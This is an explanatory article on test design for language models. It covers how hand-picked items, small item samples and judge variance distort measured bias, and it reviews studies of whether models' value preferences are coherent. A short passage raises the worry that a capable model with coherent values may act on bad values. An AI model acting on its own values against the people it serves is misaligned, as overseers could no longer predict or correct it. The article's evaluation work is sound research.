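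Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 representative data sets from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each additional percentage point of correct answers. Afterwards it fell by 0.20 points, which was no longer statistically significant. They advise caution because each correction rests on assumptions, and errors in those assumptions could add up. The comparison of matched hard sets is better evidence because the two problems should affect both groups about equally, so they can't easily explain the 5-point gap between them.

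Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, later showed mathematically that almost any kind of judge will display the hard-easy effect. The effect is therefore weak evidence for any particular fault in reasoning, including the one Tversky proposed.

### What remains of overconfidence

Harvey (1997) concluded in *Confidence in judgment* that some overconfidence remains even when the questions are representative. Brenner and colleagues point out that researchers have also found overconfidence in predictions where no experimenter picks the items, such as doctors' judgements of whether patients have pneumonia and economists' quarterly forecasts of recession.

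Overconfidence is also much larger when people have to give a range. Moore and Healy (2008), in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, describe studies in which people estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and give a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the right answer. The ranges contain it less than half the time. Juslin and colleagues accept that people do worse in this format. They attribute most of the difference to the way random errors in judgement affect a range, and a small part to people staying too close to their first guess.

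The selection of two-option quiz questions created most of what had seemed to be a large, general fault in human reasoning.

The choice of questions also affected *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe after learning an answer that one would have known it all along. Dhami and colleagues describe experiments by Anders Winman, who told people the answer to questions such as whether Egypt or Bulgaria has the higher life expectancy, and then asked which country they would have chosen. With selected questions, 14 of 20 participants did better in hindsight than in advance, compared with only 3 of 20 when the countries were drawn at random.

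### Where the choice of items mattered less

Representative items don't always change the result. Dhami and colleagues also reviewed research on judgement policies, meaning which information people use to reach a decision and how much weight they give each piece. Of the nine publications they found that compared policies under representative and unrepresentative conditions, six reported differences and three reported none.

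In one of the six, judges in San Diego set bail for invented defendants built from combinations of four features, and three of the features affected the amount. When researchers watched five of the judges in 105 real cases, only one did. In another study, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of 64 pigs described on paper and seemed to use between 9 and 11 features. Two months later they rated eight pigs from photographs and seemed to use fewer than three. Part of this difference may come from the smaller sample, because eight pigs are too few to reveal the influence of 11 features.

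The three studies that found no difference covered family doctors, arbitrators in pay disputes and visitors to shopping centres. The doctors gave similar weight to six pieces of information in written cases and in videotaped consultations. Even these findings are debatable. In the shopping study, the same feature mattered most in both the invented and the real cases, but 4 features had a statistically significant influence in the invented cases and 10 in the real ones. A study of car buyers did find different weights, but both sets of weights predicted new choices equally well. Dhami and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the nine studies.

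There might have been more evidence if Brunswik's followers had taken his advice. Of 42 studies in his tradition that used invented cases, 33 combined the features factorially and only three preserved the natural relations among them. None of the 33 removed the unrealistic cases.

The results may be mixed because the choice of items affects an average more directly than it affects the rule a person applies. Someone who applies the same rule to every case can show that rule in an unusual set of cases as well as in a normal one. But replacing some items with others changes the average, even if the person responds to each item exactly as before. Overconfidence scores and most measures of bias in language models are averages of this kind.

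### Items chosen to trip a model up

Some testers search for prompts that make a model behave badly, a practice called red-teaming. Hammond reports that many experimental psychologists saw no need for representative design because they only wanted to know what happens under the conditions they had set up. This position is reasonable for a red-teamer, because a single bad reply proves that the model can produce one, and the developer can start looking for the cause.

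Such items can't by themselves show how often the model behaves badly or which way it leans. Imagine that a model rates 10,000 pairs of job applications, identical except that one carries the name Connor and the other Mehmet. It gives both the same rating in 9,400 pairs, prefers Connor in 300 and prefers Mehmet in 300. It therefore treats the two differently 6% of the time and favors neither name overall. A tester looking for discrimination against Mehmet collects 50 pairs in which the model prefers Connor, and reports that it did so in 50 cases out of 50. Another tester, looking for discrimination against Connor, collects 50 pairs in which it prefers Mehmet. All the examples are real, but a reader couldn't tell from either list how rarely the model treats the two differently, or that it prefers each name equally often.

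A record of the failed attempts would show how often the model does this. If the first tester had to try 1,700 pairs to find the 50, readers could see that it seldom does. But that rate would apply only to the pairs the tester thought of trying, which may differ from the applications employers submit.

Testing two models on the same items normally allows a fair comparison, but not if the tester chose the items because one of the models had failed them. If both models fail 6% of all items, but not the same ones, the model used to choose the items will fail the whole collection and the other will fail only part of it. The second model will look safer although it isn't.

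The way test prompts are collected can also make a model seem to improve when nobody has changed it. Because replies vary, a model might give a biased answer to each of many prompts in 30% of runs. If a tester runs each prompt once and keeps only those that produced a biased answer, the initial failure rate on the kept prompts is 100%. When they are run again, the rate will fall to about 30%, and a developer could mistake the drop for the effect of a repair.

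A test can be unrepresentative even if no one is looking for failures. OpenAI's models, for example, scored as more biased on emotionally charged questions than on neutral ones, so their overall score depends on the proportion of charged questions in the test. If a tester raises that proportion from a tenth to a half, the models will score as more biased, even though their answer to each question is the same.

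## How many items does a conclusion need?

A tester can avoid a slanted set of items by drawing them at random from a defined population. A second random draw would still give a somewhat different score, and the fewer the items, the bigger the difference is likely to be. Psychologists have known since the 1960s how to include this uncertainty in their statistics, but many left it out anyway, and so do many people who test language models.

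Coleman raised the problem in 1964 with a thought experiment that Clark made famous in 1973. In the version retold in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024), two experimenters study whether people do better at a task such as spelling with nouns or with verbs. In truth, the type of word makes no difference. Each experimenter draws a few nouns and verbs at random and recruits participants. The first happens to get easy nouns, and the second gets easy verbs. With enough participants, both find a statistically significant effect and publish opposite conclusions. Each has good evidence about the words on their own list but none about nouns and verbs in general. Clark called this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

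Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, describe a more absurd case in which many laboratories show people photographs and time how quickly they recognise a landscape. Each laboratory compares photographs whose computer files have an odd number of bytes with those that have an even number. The number of bytes can't affect anyone's reactions, but in any small set of photographs one group will be slightly easier by chance. With enough participants, nearly every laboratory would report a significant effect, half of them in each direction. In the same way, if verbs were a little easier than nouns, a study could conclude that nouns were easier. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words and found that in extreme cases false positives could be at least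 ten times as common as intended.

### Fixed and random effects

Statisticians treat a factor as *fixed* when the conclusion is only about the instances in the study, and as *random* when those instances stand for others that the researcher could have used. In a comparison of Claude with Grok, the model is a fixed factor because the conclusion is only about those two models. If the comparison uses ten moral dilemmas to represent moral dilemmas in general, the dilemmas are a random factor.

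Psychologists routinely treat participants as random, but they often average over the stimuli before the analysis, which treats the stimuli as fixed. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny proposed mixed models as a general remedy. These statistical models include both fixed and random effects, and they estimate the variation among participants and among stimuli separately. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most brain researchers would object to a study comparing five very different people with five others, yet many of them make the same kind of comparison with stimuli.

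Treating test items as fixed is legitimate if the conclusion covers only those items. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer checking whether an update changed a model's answers to 200 standard questions needs only a result about those questions, but anyone who calls the model left-leaning needs a result about the wider set.

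### Working out the uncertainty

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model is more willing to mock left-wing politicians than right-wing ones. She picks *k* politicians from each side, asks *n* times for a mocking poem about each, and records how often the model agrees. Two quantities determine how far chance could move the result:

- σ²_item, the *item variance*, is how much the model's true rate of agreement differs from one politician to another on the same side. The true rate is what she would find after endless repeats.
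- σ²_within is how much single answers about one politician vary around that politician's true rate.

If she draws the politicians at random, the variance of the difference between the two sides is

2(σ²_item/k + σ²_within/(kn))

The 2 is there because both sides contribute. The number of calls per item, *n*, appears only in the second term, so increasing *n* shrinks that term towards zero and leaves the first term unchanged.

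Say the model agrees 50% of the time on average and the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, so σ²_item is 400. A single answer, scored as 0 or 100, has a variance of *p*(100 − *p*) when the true rate is *p*%. Averaged over all the politicians, this variance is 2,500 − 400 = 2,100.

If 500 calls per side are split among five politicians, at 100 calls per politician, the variance is 2(400/5 + 2,100/500) = 168.4, and the standard error, its square root, is about 13 points. Splitting the same 500 calls among fifty politicians, at 10 calls per politician, reduces the variance to 2(400/50 + 2,100/500) = 24.4 and the standard error to about 4.9 points.

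The last column below gives each design's *power*, which is its chance of finding a significant difference if the model's true rates on the two sides differ by 10 points on average.

| Items per side | Calls per item | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 13.0 points | 10% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 12.7 points | 11% |
| 50 | 10 | 4.9 points | 52% |
| 100 | 5 | 4.0 points | 69% |
| 500 | 1 | 3.2 points | 88% |

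In the second row, the tester makes a hundred times as many calls as in the first and gains almost no precision. If she treated her 500 calls per side as 500 separate observations, she would calculate a standard error of 3.2 points in every row but the second. That figure is correct only in the last row, where each call is about a different politician. With five politicians, the true standard error is about four times as large.

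She can also solve the formula for the number of items. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, she needs about 63 politicians per side even with unlimited calls, and about 96 with ten calls per politician. Detecting a 5-point difference takes four times as many. These numbers depend on the item variance, which she has to estimate from a pilot study. If a model almost always agrees for some items and almost always refuses for others, the standard deviation can exceed 40 points, and the minimum for a 10-point difference rises from 63 items per side to more than 250.

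Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show the same ceiling for experiments on people. When the number of stimuli (the people or things participants respond to) is fixed, adding participants raises power only to a limit, which can be far below 100%. In their experience, many researchers assume that enough participants will give them enough power. In one field they cite, the average study had 80 participants and only 12 stimuli. When participants and stimuli vary about equally, adding to the smaller group usually raises power more. Going from 10 stimuli to 20 is likely to help much more than going from 300 participants to 310.

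The two terms can differ greatly between tests with the same average score. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models did well on some questions and worse on others, but were fairly consistent when asked the same question again. On problems about logical fallacies, scores differed less from question to question, but repeated answers to the same question varied more. Asking each question more times would therefore remove more of the uncertainty for the fallacy problems, while adding new questions would be especially valuable for the table problems.

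Judd and colleagues also recommend using the same items in both conditions when possible. If a tester sends each job application under two names, differences in quality cancel out, because a strong application gets high marks under either name. She then only has to worry about whether the name's effect differs between applications. But she can't use the same name for both ethnic groups, so she still needs many names.

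### Repeated calls are not participants

Giving a model the same item 100 times is more like asking one forgetful person a question 100 times than like asking 100 participants. Participants are different people, and the differences among them show how far a result might change with another group. The 100 calls are all draws from one model's probabilities for one item, so they show what those probabilities are.

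Repeating each prompt does keep researchers from mistaking chance variation for an effect of the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that this can happen when a researcher compares one reply to each of two prompts.

Most value tests are about a named model, so they don't need a sample of models. Their main sample is the items, and asking fifty items a thousand times each still gives a sample of only fifty items. A tester would need a sample of models to draw conclusions about language models in general, but there are few to choose from, and many are hardly independent because they learned from overlapping text.

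Published margins of error often leave out variation among test items. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined a leaderboard for computer tasks whose margins reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. By those margins, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models were clearly different. After Messing included variation among the tasks and among the software set-ups in which the models worked, the ranges overlapped for all 16 pairs.

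### Prompts, judges and runs

Besides the items, a score may depend on the wording of the instructions, the judge that marks the answers and the run. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, estimates how much of a score's variance comes from each source and from combinations of them. Researchers first run a small study in which they vary all of these sources, and then calculate how precise other designs would be. As in the formula above, reducing the variance from one source requires more samples of that source, so adding items does not reduce the variance that comes from the choice of judge.

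Kishore's *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) works through an example with artificial data. Three models use four versions of the instructions to rate 120 written requests. Five runs of the same model with the same instructions agree at about 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement. But the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 if it has to hold for other models and instructions. Four more runs with the same model and instructions raise it to 0.78, while two models with two versions of the instructions reach 0.88 with only four calls. Kishore built these patterns into the data, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't show how actual models behave.

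Messing applied the theory to real models, first on a safety benchmark in which three judge models decided whether replies were unsafe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Differences among items within the same category of harm accounted for 20.8%, and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by about half. In this study and a similar one on ideology, the correct standard errors were about 2.1 to 3.3 times as large as the usual ones.

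The result was very different for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge. About 80% of the variance came from differences among questions, and only 2.7% from the wording of the instructions. Forced-choice value tests don't need a judge either, so they too would probably benefit more from new items than from new runs. But knowledge questions have correct answers, and a model's stated values may depend more on wording than its knowledge does.

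Judges can also limit what a comparison of models can achieve. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgements in which up to nine judge models scored the answers of dozens of AI systems, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5. A judge that is strict with everyone does no harm to a ranking. The trouble comes from judges that favour particular systems, for instance because they like one system's style. With a single judge, that preference affects every item, so its variance is not divided by the number of items. As the number of items grows, the reliability of the comparison approaches

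σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system×judge)

where σ²_system is the variance from real differences between systems and σ²_system×judge is the variance from judges disagreeing about particular systems. More items can't push reliability past this ceiling.

Researchers conventionally want a reliability of at least 0.8. With current judge models, Anand estimated a ceiling of 0.798 for questions from MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test. It took five judges to reach 0.8 with 30 of these questions. The ceiling for three other question sets was between 0.83 and 0.93, so one judge could be enough. All four ceilings were lower when Anand added an old judge model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate.

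When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling was 0.986, close to the maximum of 1. This estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the low end of its range, 0.934, was above every ceiling for scores. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, a bias that testers can balance out by using both orders.

The same problem could arise in a test of political even-handedness. If the judge likes the way one model hedges, it may rate that model as fairer on every topic. Adding a thousand topics would then only give a more precise measure of the judge's taste.

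### When nobody drew the items at random

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argues that psychologists' conclusions are usually much broader than their statistics allow. Suppose students at one university read forty words about cleanliness and then judge six moral dilemmas. The usual analysis supports a conclusion about those forty words and six dilemmas, but the article will probably draw one about cleanliness and morality in general. Yarkoni would model the stimuli as random effects, and he extends the argument to other things researchers hold constant, such as the task and the laboratory.

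Even a random sample supports conclusions only about the population it was drawn from. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach". It was right for 48% of 500 lists, with a margin of error of about 4 points. When they replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it was right for 30%. That 18-point drop is far larger than the margin of error, which applied to lists of "mango" and "peach" and not to counting in general.

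One reply to Yarkoni is that treating items as random doesn't justify the broader conclusion either. The formula assumes that the items were drawn at random from the population, but researchers usually write their items or borrow them from an earlier study. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that earlier advice calls for dozens or even hundreds of stimuli while implicitly assuming that any sample of them is representative. The blog recommends choosing stimuli to test whether an effect has the supposed cause, and plotting the results for each stimulus. Frossard and Renaud see less of a problem, because in their view a random effect only means that the researcher could have used other stimuli and wants the conclusion to cover them.

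The objection is right about bias. If a designer prefers questions on which the model sides with the left, fifty more questions from the same designer will have the same slant, and the standard error will shrink while the score stays biased. But Frossard and Renaud are right that the calculation is still useful. It estimates how much the score would change if the same designer wrote another set of items in the same way, provided that the items are reasonably independent of one another. This is usually a lower limit on the uncertainty about the wider population, because it leaves out the designer's slant.

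A lower limit is enough to reject some conclusions. In the invented example of ten policy proposals, the first designer expected a score of 68% left and the second, who used six of the ten, expected 50%. The standard errors were below one point when they reflected only chance variation in the answers, but including the differences among proposals raises them to about 14 points for the first designer and 20 for the second. The first designer's score is then compatible with an even split, so it does not support the report that the model leans left, even for proposals of the kind that designer would choose.

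A result that passes this check still needs an argument that the items cover what the conclusion is about. Messing gives the example of a test for toxic language that leaves out coded hate speech. With enough items, such a test can give a very precise score, but the score doesn't measure how the model handles coded hate speech.

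## Are models' values coherent, or only coherent on the items chosen?

The claim that AI models have coherent values rests largely on one set of about 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between them and concluded that the more capable models have value systems of their own. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the same set, added slightly better and slightly worse versions of each, and concluded that earlier work had overstated the models' coherence.

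Mazeika and colleagues worry that a model with coherent values may act on them, and that those values may be bad. Ajayi and colleagues worry instead about a model without coherent values, because nobody could predict its choice in one situation from its choice in another.

### From choices to utilities

For choices to fit one consistent ordering, they must be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if they contain no cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot and the parrot to the kayak. No set of utilities can match a cycle, because the kayak's utility would have to be higher than itself.

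Models' choices are never perfectly consistent, so the utilities in the study include a variance. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order, at a temperature of 1. The order matters because a model sometimes picks the same letter in both orders, regardless of the outcome it stands for. GPT-4o did this when offered a car or $3,000, answering A both times. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car in both. The team therefore interprets a constant A as indifference, and averaging over the two orders counts it as a 50–50 split. This averaging also made the utilities fit better for a wide range of models.

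Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues first compared each outcome with two others chosen at random and fitted an initial set of utilities. They then concentrated on pairs whose utilities looked close and on outcomes that had come up least often. In total, they used 8,965 comparisons to estimate 1,000 numbers, two for each outcome. Each outcome appeared in about 36 comparisons on average.

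To test the result, they drew other pairs at random and checked whether the model mostly chose the outcome with the higher utility. GPT-4o did so in 92.0% of pairs, compared with 50.3% for a fake model that picked A or B at random. The team also drew sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles. Random answers produced a cycle about a third of the time, and GPT-4o's answers did so about 2.5% of the time. For the largest models, the team reports a rate below 1%.

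The claim that coherence grows with scale comes from comparing models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rather than by their number of parameters. The utilities predicted the choices of higher-scoring models better, with a correlation of 0.76. In the first version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues also found that higher-scoring models had firmer preferences (0.80) and fewer preference cycles (−0.79). Their better-known results, such as the rate at which GPT-4o trades lives in one country for lives in another, use utilities fitted in the same way.

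The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, and when the team added typing errors, replaced the labels A and B, or put long passages of software engineering before the questions. These checks changed how the outcomes were presented but didn't test new ones.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence about new items

Mazeika and colleagues tested the utilities on held-out pairs, but both outcomes in a test pair had normally appeared in dozens of other comparisons. The fit gives no way to work out the utility of an outcome outside the original 500, even if it is an old outcome with a few words changed. Chess ratings have the same limit. Once 500 players have each played 36 games, their ratings will predict most of the games they haven't yet played against each other, but not how a newcomer will do.

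Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's broader objection that one can always fit a utility function to a set of choices. The objection is too harsh on the original study, because random answers did not produce a good fit. Raising the fit from 50% to 92% requires a real ordering of the outcomes, but a very coarse one is enough.

Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into six equal bands, from dreadful to wonderful. It always prefers an outcome from a higher band. Within a band it has no order at all, and its answer about any pair is arbitrary. Two outcomes drawn at random fall in the same band 16.5% of the time, and for those pairs the utilities can only guess. The expected accuracy is

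83.5% + ½ × 16.5% ≈ 92%

which is GPT-4o's score. A cycle would need three outcomes from the same band. That happens in 2.7% of triples, and a quarter of those would form a cycle by chance, so the model would have cycles in only 0.7% of triples. It would do as well as the best models on both tests without any consistent preference among the 83 or so outcomes in each band.

GPT-4o may well have a finer ranking than this, but random pairs are a poor way to detect it because most are easy to decide, such as a kayak against an asteroid strike, both of which are on the list. The score depends on how many close comparisons the test contains, as with the pairs of cities in the research on overconfidence.

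Another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues goes beyond the fixed list by testing lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. For a consistent chooser, a lottery's utility should equal the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between this prediction and the utility implied by the models' choices was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.87). The same trend appeared when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of a future election. So in capable models, the utilities of old items help predict those of new items, at least when the new items are mixtures of old ones.

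### Seven steps from worse to better

Ajayi and colleagues tried another kind of new item. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They turned outcomes from the original list into 100 ladders of seven steps, with each step better than the last and the original outcome at step 4. In an invented example, the ladder for "You receive a kayak" starts with a kayak that has a cracked hull and ends with a superb one.

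They compared every step with the same 30 fixed statements, which also came from the original list. Each comparison had 20 trials, ten in each order, for a total of 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, the shares of trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome. Each model therefore produced 3,000 curves.

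A curve is *strictly monotone*, in the team's terms, if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 90% |

The lower curve fails because the model chose the ladder's outcome in 10 of 20 trials at step 4 but only 9 at step 5.

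The team tested ten models, six of them both with and without *reasoning*, a mode in which the model works through the question before answering. An average of 59.5% of curves passed across all 16 set-ups, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. On a different test, 77.2% of curves showed a statistically significant upward trend. The table shows the six models tested in both modes.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
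|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The models were clearly responding to the steps. If seven different win rates came in random order, only one curve in 5,040 would pass. In 1,434 of 1,497 combinations of ladder and model, knowing the step also helped predict choices the team had held back. The models' choices mostly shifted in the right direction, but often not at every step.

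Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures are contradictions by the models' own standards. When a model saw two steps of the same ladder side by side, it chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Yet the same model might prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to a fixed statement, and that statement to step 5, which is a cycle. The original search for cycles would rarely have found one like this, because three outcomes drawn at random seldom include two that are nearly equal. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a model can rank very different outcomes consistently and still be unreliable about small differences.

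However, not every failed curve contains a cycle. If the win rate drops from 95% to 90%, the model prefers the ladder's outcome both times. The paper defines a count of clear switches in preference within a curve but gives no results for it.

The team expects a coherent chooser to pass close to 100% of the time. No people took the test, so we don't know whether they would do better than 59.5%.

### Are the failures noise?

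Strict monotonicity is a harsh standard, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because a curve fails if it falls at any one of its six steps. If falls were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that the win rate fell at only about 8% of steps.

The failing curves typically seem to have fallen by much more than one answer in 20, though. The team also measured how well the closest curve that only rises or only falls fits each set of win rates, where 1 is a perfect fit. The failing curve in the example above would score 0.997, but the average over all curves was 0.932. Curves that pass score 1, so the failing ones must have averaged roughly 0.83.

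But a very small change in the model can cause a large fall in the win rate. The team used a temperature of 0, so a model that gives A a probability of 51% will answer A almost every time. If a slightly different wording lowers that probability to 49%, it will answer B almost every time. Near-ties could therefore also explain why most win rates were close to 0 or 100%, which Ajayi and colleagues take as a sign that the models made decisive choices. At a temperature of 1, which the original study used, a near-tie would have produced a roughly even split.

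The low temperature also weakens the evidence for trends. When a model answers with a single letter and nearly always gives the same one, 20 trials contain little more information than two, one for each order. The trend test treats them as 20 independent observations, so it finds significant trends too easily.

The lowest score, 10.1%, needs particular caution. It belongs to GLM-4.5 Base, a model without the later training that produces a chat assistant, and the team scored it from the probabilities it gave to each answer. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so this method could turn a flat stretch, which would pass, into tiny rises and falls. The paper's appendix attributes the low score to curves that trend the wrong way, but this is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which 87.4% of this model's curves have a significant upward trend.

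### Flat curves pass too

A flat curve passes because it never falls. If every version of the kayak loses to a cure for cancer, the win rate is 0% at all seven steps. Nothing is wrong with that preference, but the curve can't show whether the model ranks the kayaks consistently.

This matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves passed, but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, the smallest share of any set-up. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without a significant upward trend.

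Requiring both a pass and a significant trend would put Nemotron-3-Super without reasoning ahead of Opus with reasoning, which leads by 8 points on the pass rate alone. At most 58.0% of Opus's curves can meet both conditions. For Nemotron, 71.9% of curves passed and 89.6% had a significant trend, so at least 61.5% must have done both.

The number of flat curves also depends on which 30 fixed statements the team chose. If they are all far better or far worse than anything on the ladders, even a model with no order among the kayaks will pass. Statements close in value to the ladders give such a model many more chances to fail. A different 30 could therefore have produced a noticeably different pass rate.

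### How 510 outcomes became 100 ladders

Ajayi and colleagues count 510 outcomes in 30 categories in the original set, slightly more than the 500 outcomes that the first team reports. They kept 12 categories with 181 outcomes, built 146 ladders and retained 100 of those ladders after an audit. Their results therefore concern about a fifth of the original outcomes.

The exclusions follow from the method, since a ladder needs one end that is clearly better. The team dropped outcomes with no obvious better direction, such as a 20% rise in the number of Hindus in the world, and all-or-nothing policies, such as abolishing the US Electoral College. These decisions are reasonable, but they remove many of the disputed questions that make people curious about a model's values.

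Less obviously, the team also removed outcomes that differ only in amount, including gifts of $1, $5, $10 and so on up to $100 million. Sums of money form a ladder whose order nobody could dispute. When GPT-4o chose between a car and each of three sums, its preference for the money never fell as the sum rose. The remaining ladders vary in quality or severity, where neighbouring steps are easier to confuse. Ajayi and colleagues accept that the models may be unable to distinguish some steps, in which case a fall in preference between them reflects a flaw in the ladder.

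AI models did much of the work on the ladders. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, people reviewed them and marked 35 for revision, and GPT-5.5 carried out the audit. To survive, a ladder had to pass three tests:

- GPT-5.5 had to choose the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons. Of the 146 ladders, 123 passed.
- GPT-5.5 had to put all seven steps in the intended order after seeing them shuffled, and 109 ladders passed.
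- GPT-5.5 looked for steps that changed something besides the intended property. It cleared 9 ladders, rejected 22 and reached no firm verdict on 115, which the team kept in.

So at least 91 of the final 100 ladders must come from the group without a firm verdict. If a better kayak is also harder to carry, a model could reasonably choose it less often without being inconsistent.

The 97.3% agreement in direct comparisons is a good reply to this, because it suggests that the models themselves regarded the higher steps as better. But the reply is incomplete, because when two sentences differ by only a few words, a model can easily tell which one the writer intended as the improvement. The comparison is therefore partly a test of reading. A coherent chooser should still be consistent in both settings, but agreement about the order doesn't show that a model strongly prefers the higher step.

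Opus wrote the ladders and also got the highest pass rate, and the study can't rule out that it found its own wording easier to rank. Models related to the auditor gained no visible advantage, since the three GPT-5.4 models without reasoning were among the five lowest scorers.

### Differences between categories

Coherence seemed to vary greatly by topic. These are the average pass rates for the two weakest categories and the strongest one:

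| Category | Ladders | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal freedom | 3 | 38% | 39% |
| Religion | 1 | 40% | 43% |
| Life and species | 4 | 68% | 89% |

Individual models varied even more. GPT-5.4 with reasoning ranged from 10% to 90% across the categories, and Opus without reasoning scored 43% on religion and 93% on life and species.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. People disagree about religion and freedom more than about protecting life. The team argues that if the failures were simply imprecision, they would be spread evenly across topics.

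There are too few ladders on religion, freedom and life to support firm conclusions about those topics. Religion has only one. It has 30 curves per model, but all of them use the same seven statements, so awkward wording in one statement could spoil many curves at once. Freedom has three ladders and life has four, which is not much better. US politics, the largest category, has 29 and would support a firmer conclusion.

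Flat curves could also explain part of the gap. The team points out that every category has the same ladder structure, but that doesn't make the categories equally difficult. If the models prefer saving a species to nearly all of the 30 fixed statements, the win rate will stay close to 100% and the curves will pass easily. Outcomes about personal freedom may be closer in value to the fixed statements.

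### Size and reasoning

Ajayi and colleagues found that coherence did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the pass rate rose from 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 54.1% for Mini, but fell to 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Mini also had the highest pass rate of the three with reasoning on. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the full GPT-5.4 did with it. The team speculates that *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, makes the small model's values more coherent.

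This does not refute the original finding about scale. Mazeika and colleagues compared many models, some of them very weak, using MMLU scores and a test with mostly easy pairs. The ladder study compared three sizes from one family, plus a few unrelated models, on much finer distinctions. Very weak models may well be incoherent about everything, even though size makes no consistent difference to how coherent capable models are on close comparisons.

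The evidence that reasoning helps also comes mostly from the three GPT-5.4 models, whose pass rates rose by 17 to 33 points when it was turned on. Opus gained 4 points and Nemotron 2, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost 9. The prompt changed as well, telling the models to take their time and reason, so the gains may not come from the reasoning mode alone.

In all six models, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend, so some of the higher pass rates may come from flatter curves rather than better ordering. We can be sure of a real gain only for GPT-5.4 Nano, where the share of curves that both pass and show a significant upward trend rose from at most 25.3% without reasoning to at least 35.0% with it.

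## How much of a measured bias comes from the wording?

The best-known bias reported in a language model is probably GPT-4o's unequal treatment of nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues found that the 2024 OpenAI model's choices traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. They calculated these *exchange rates* from the same kind of forced choice that they used as evidence of coherence. Others have since repeated the calculation with different wordings and newer models, and the rates have often changed a great deal.

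### How to calculate an exchange rate

Each item names a number of people from some group, such as "600 people who identify as Christian are saved from terminal illness". The model chooses between many pairs of these statements, which differ in the number, the group or both. Mazeika and colleagues then fit a utility to every statement, as they did for their 500 outcomes, and draw a curve for each group through the utilities of the different numbers:

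U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, b is the utility of saving one person, and a is how quickly the utility rises as the number grows. The curve often fits closely, and the team leaves out the groups for which it doesn't. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers at which their utilities are equal. If both curves have the same a, that ratio is

N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

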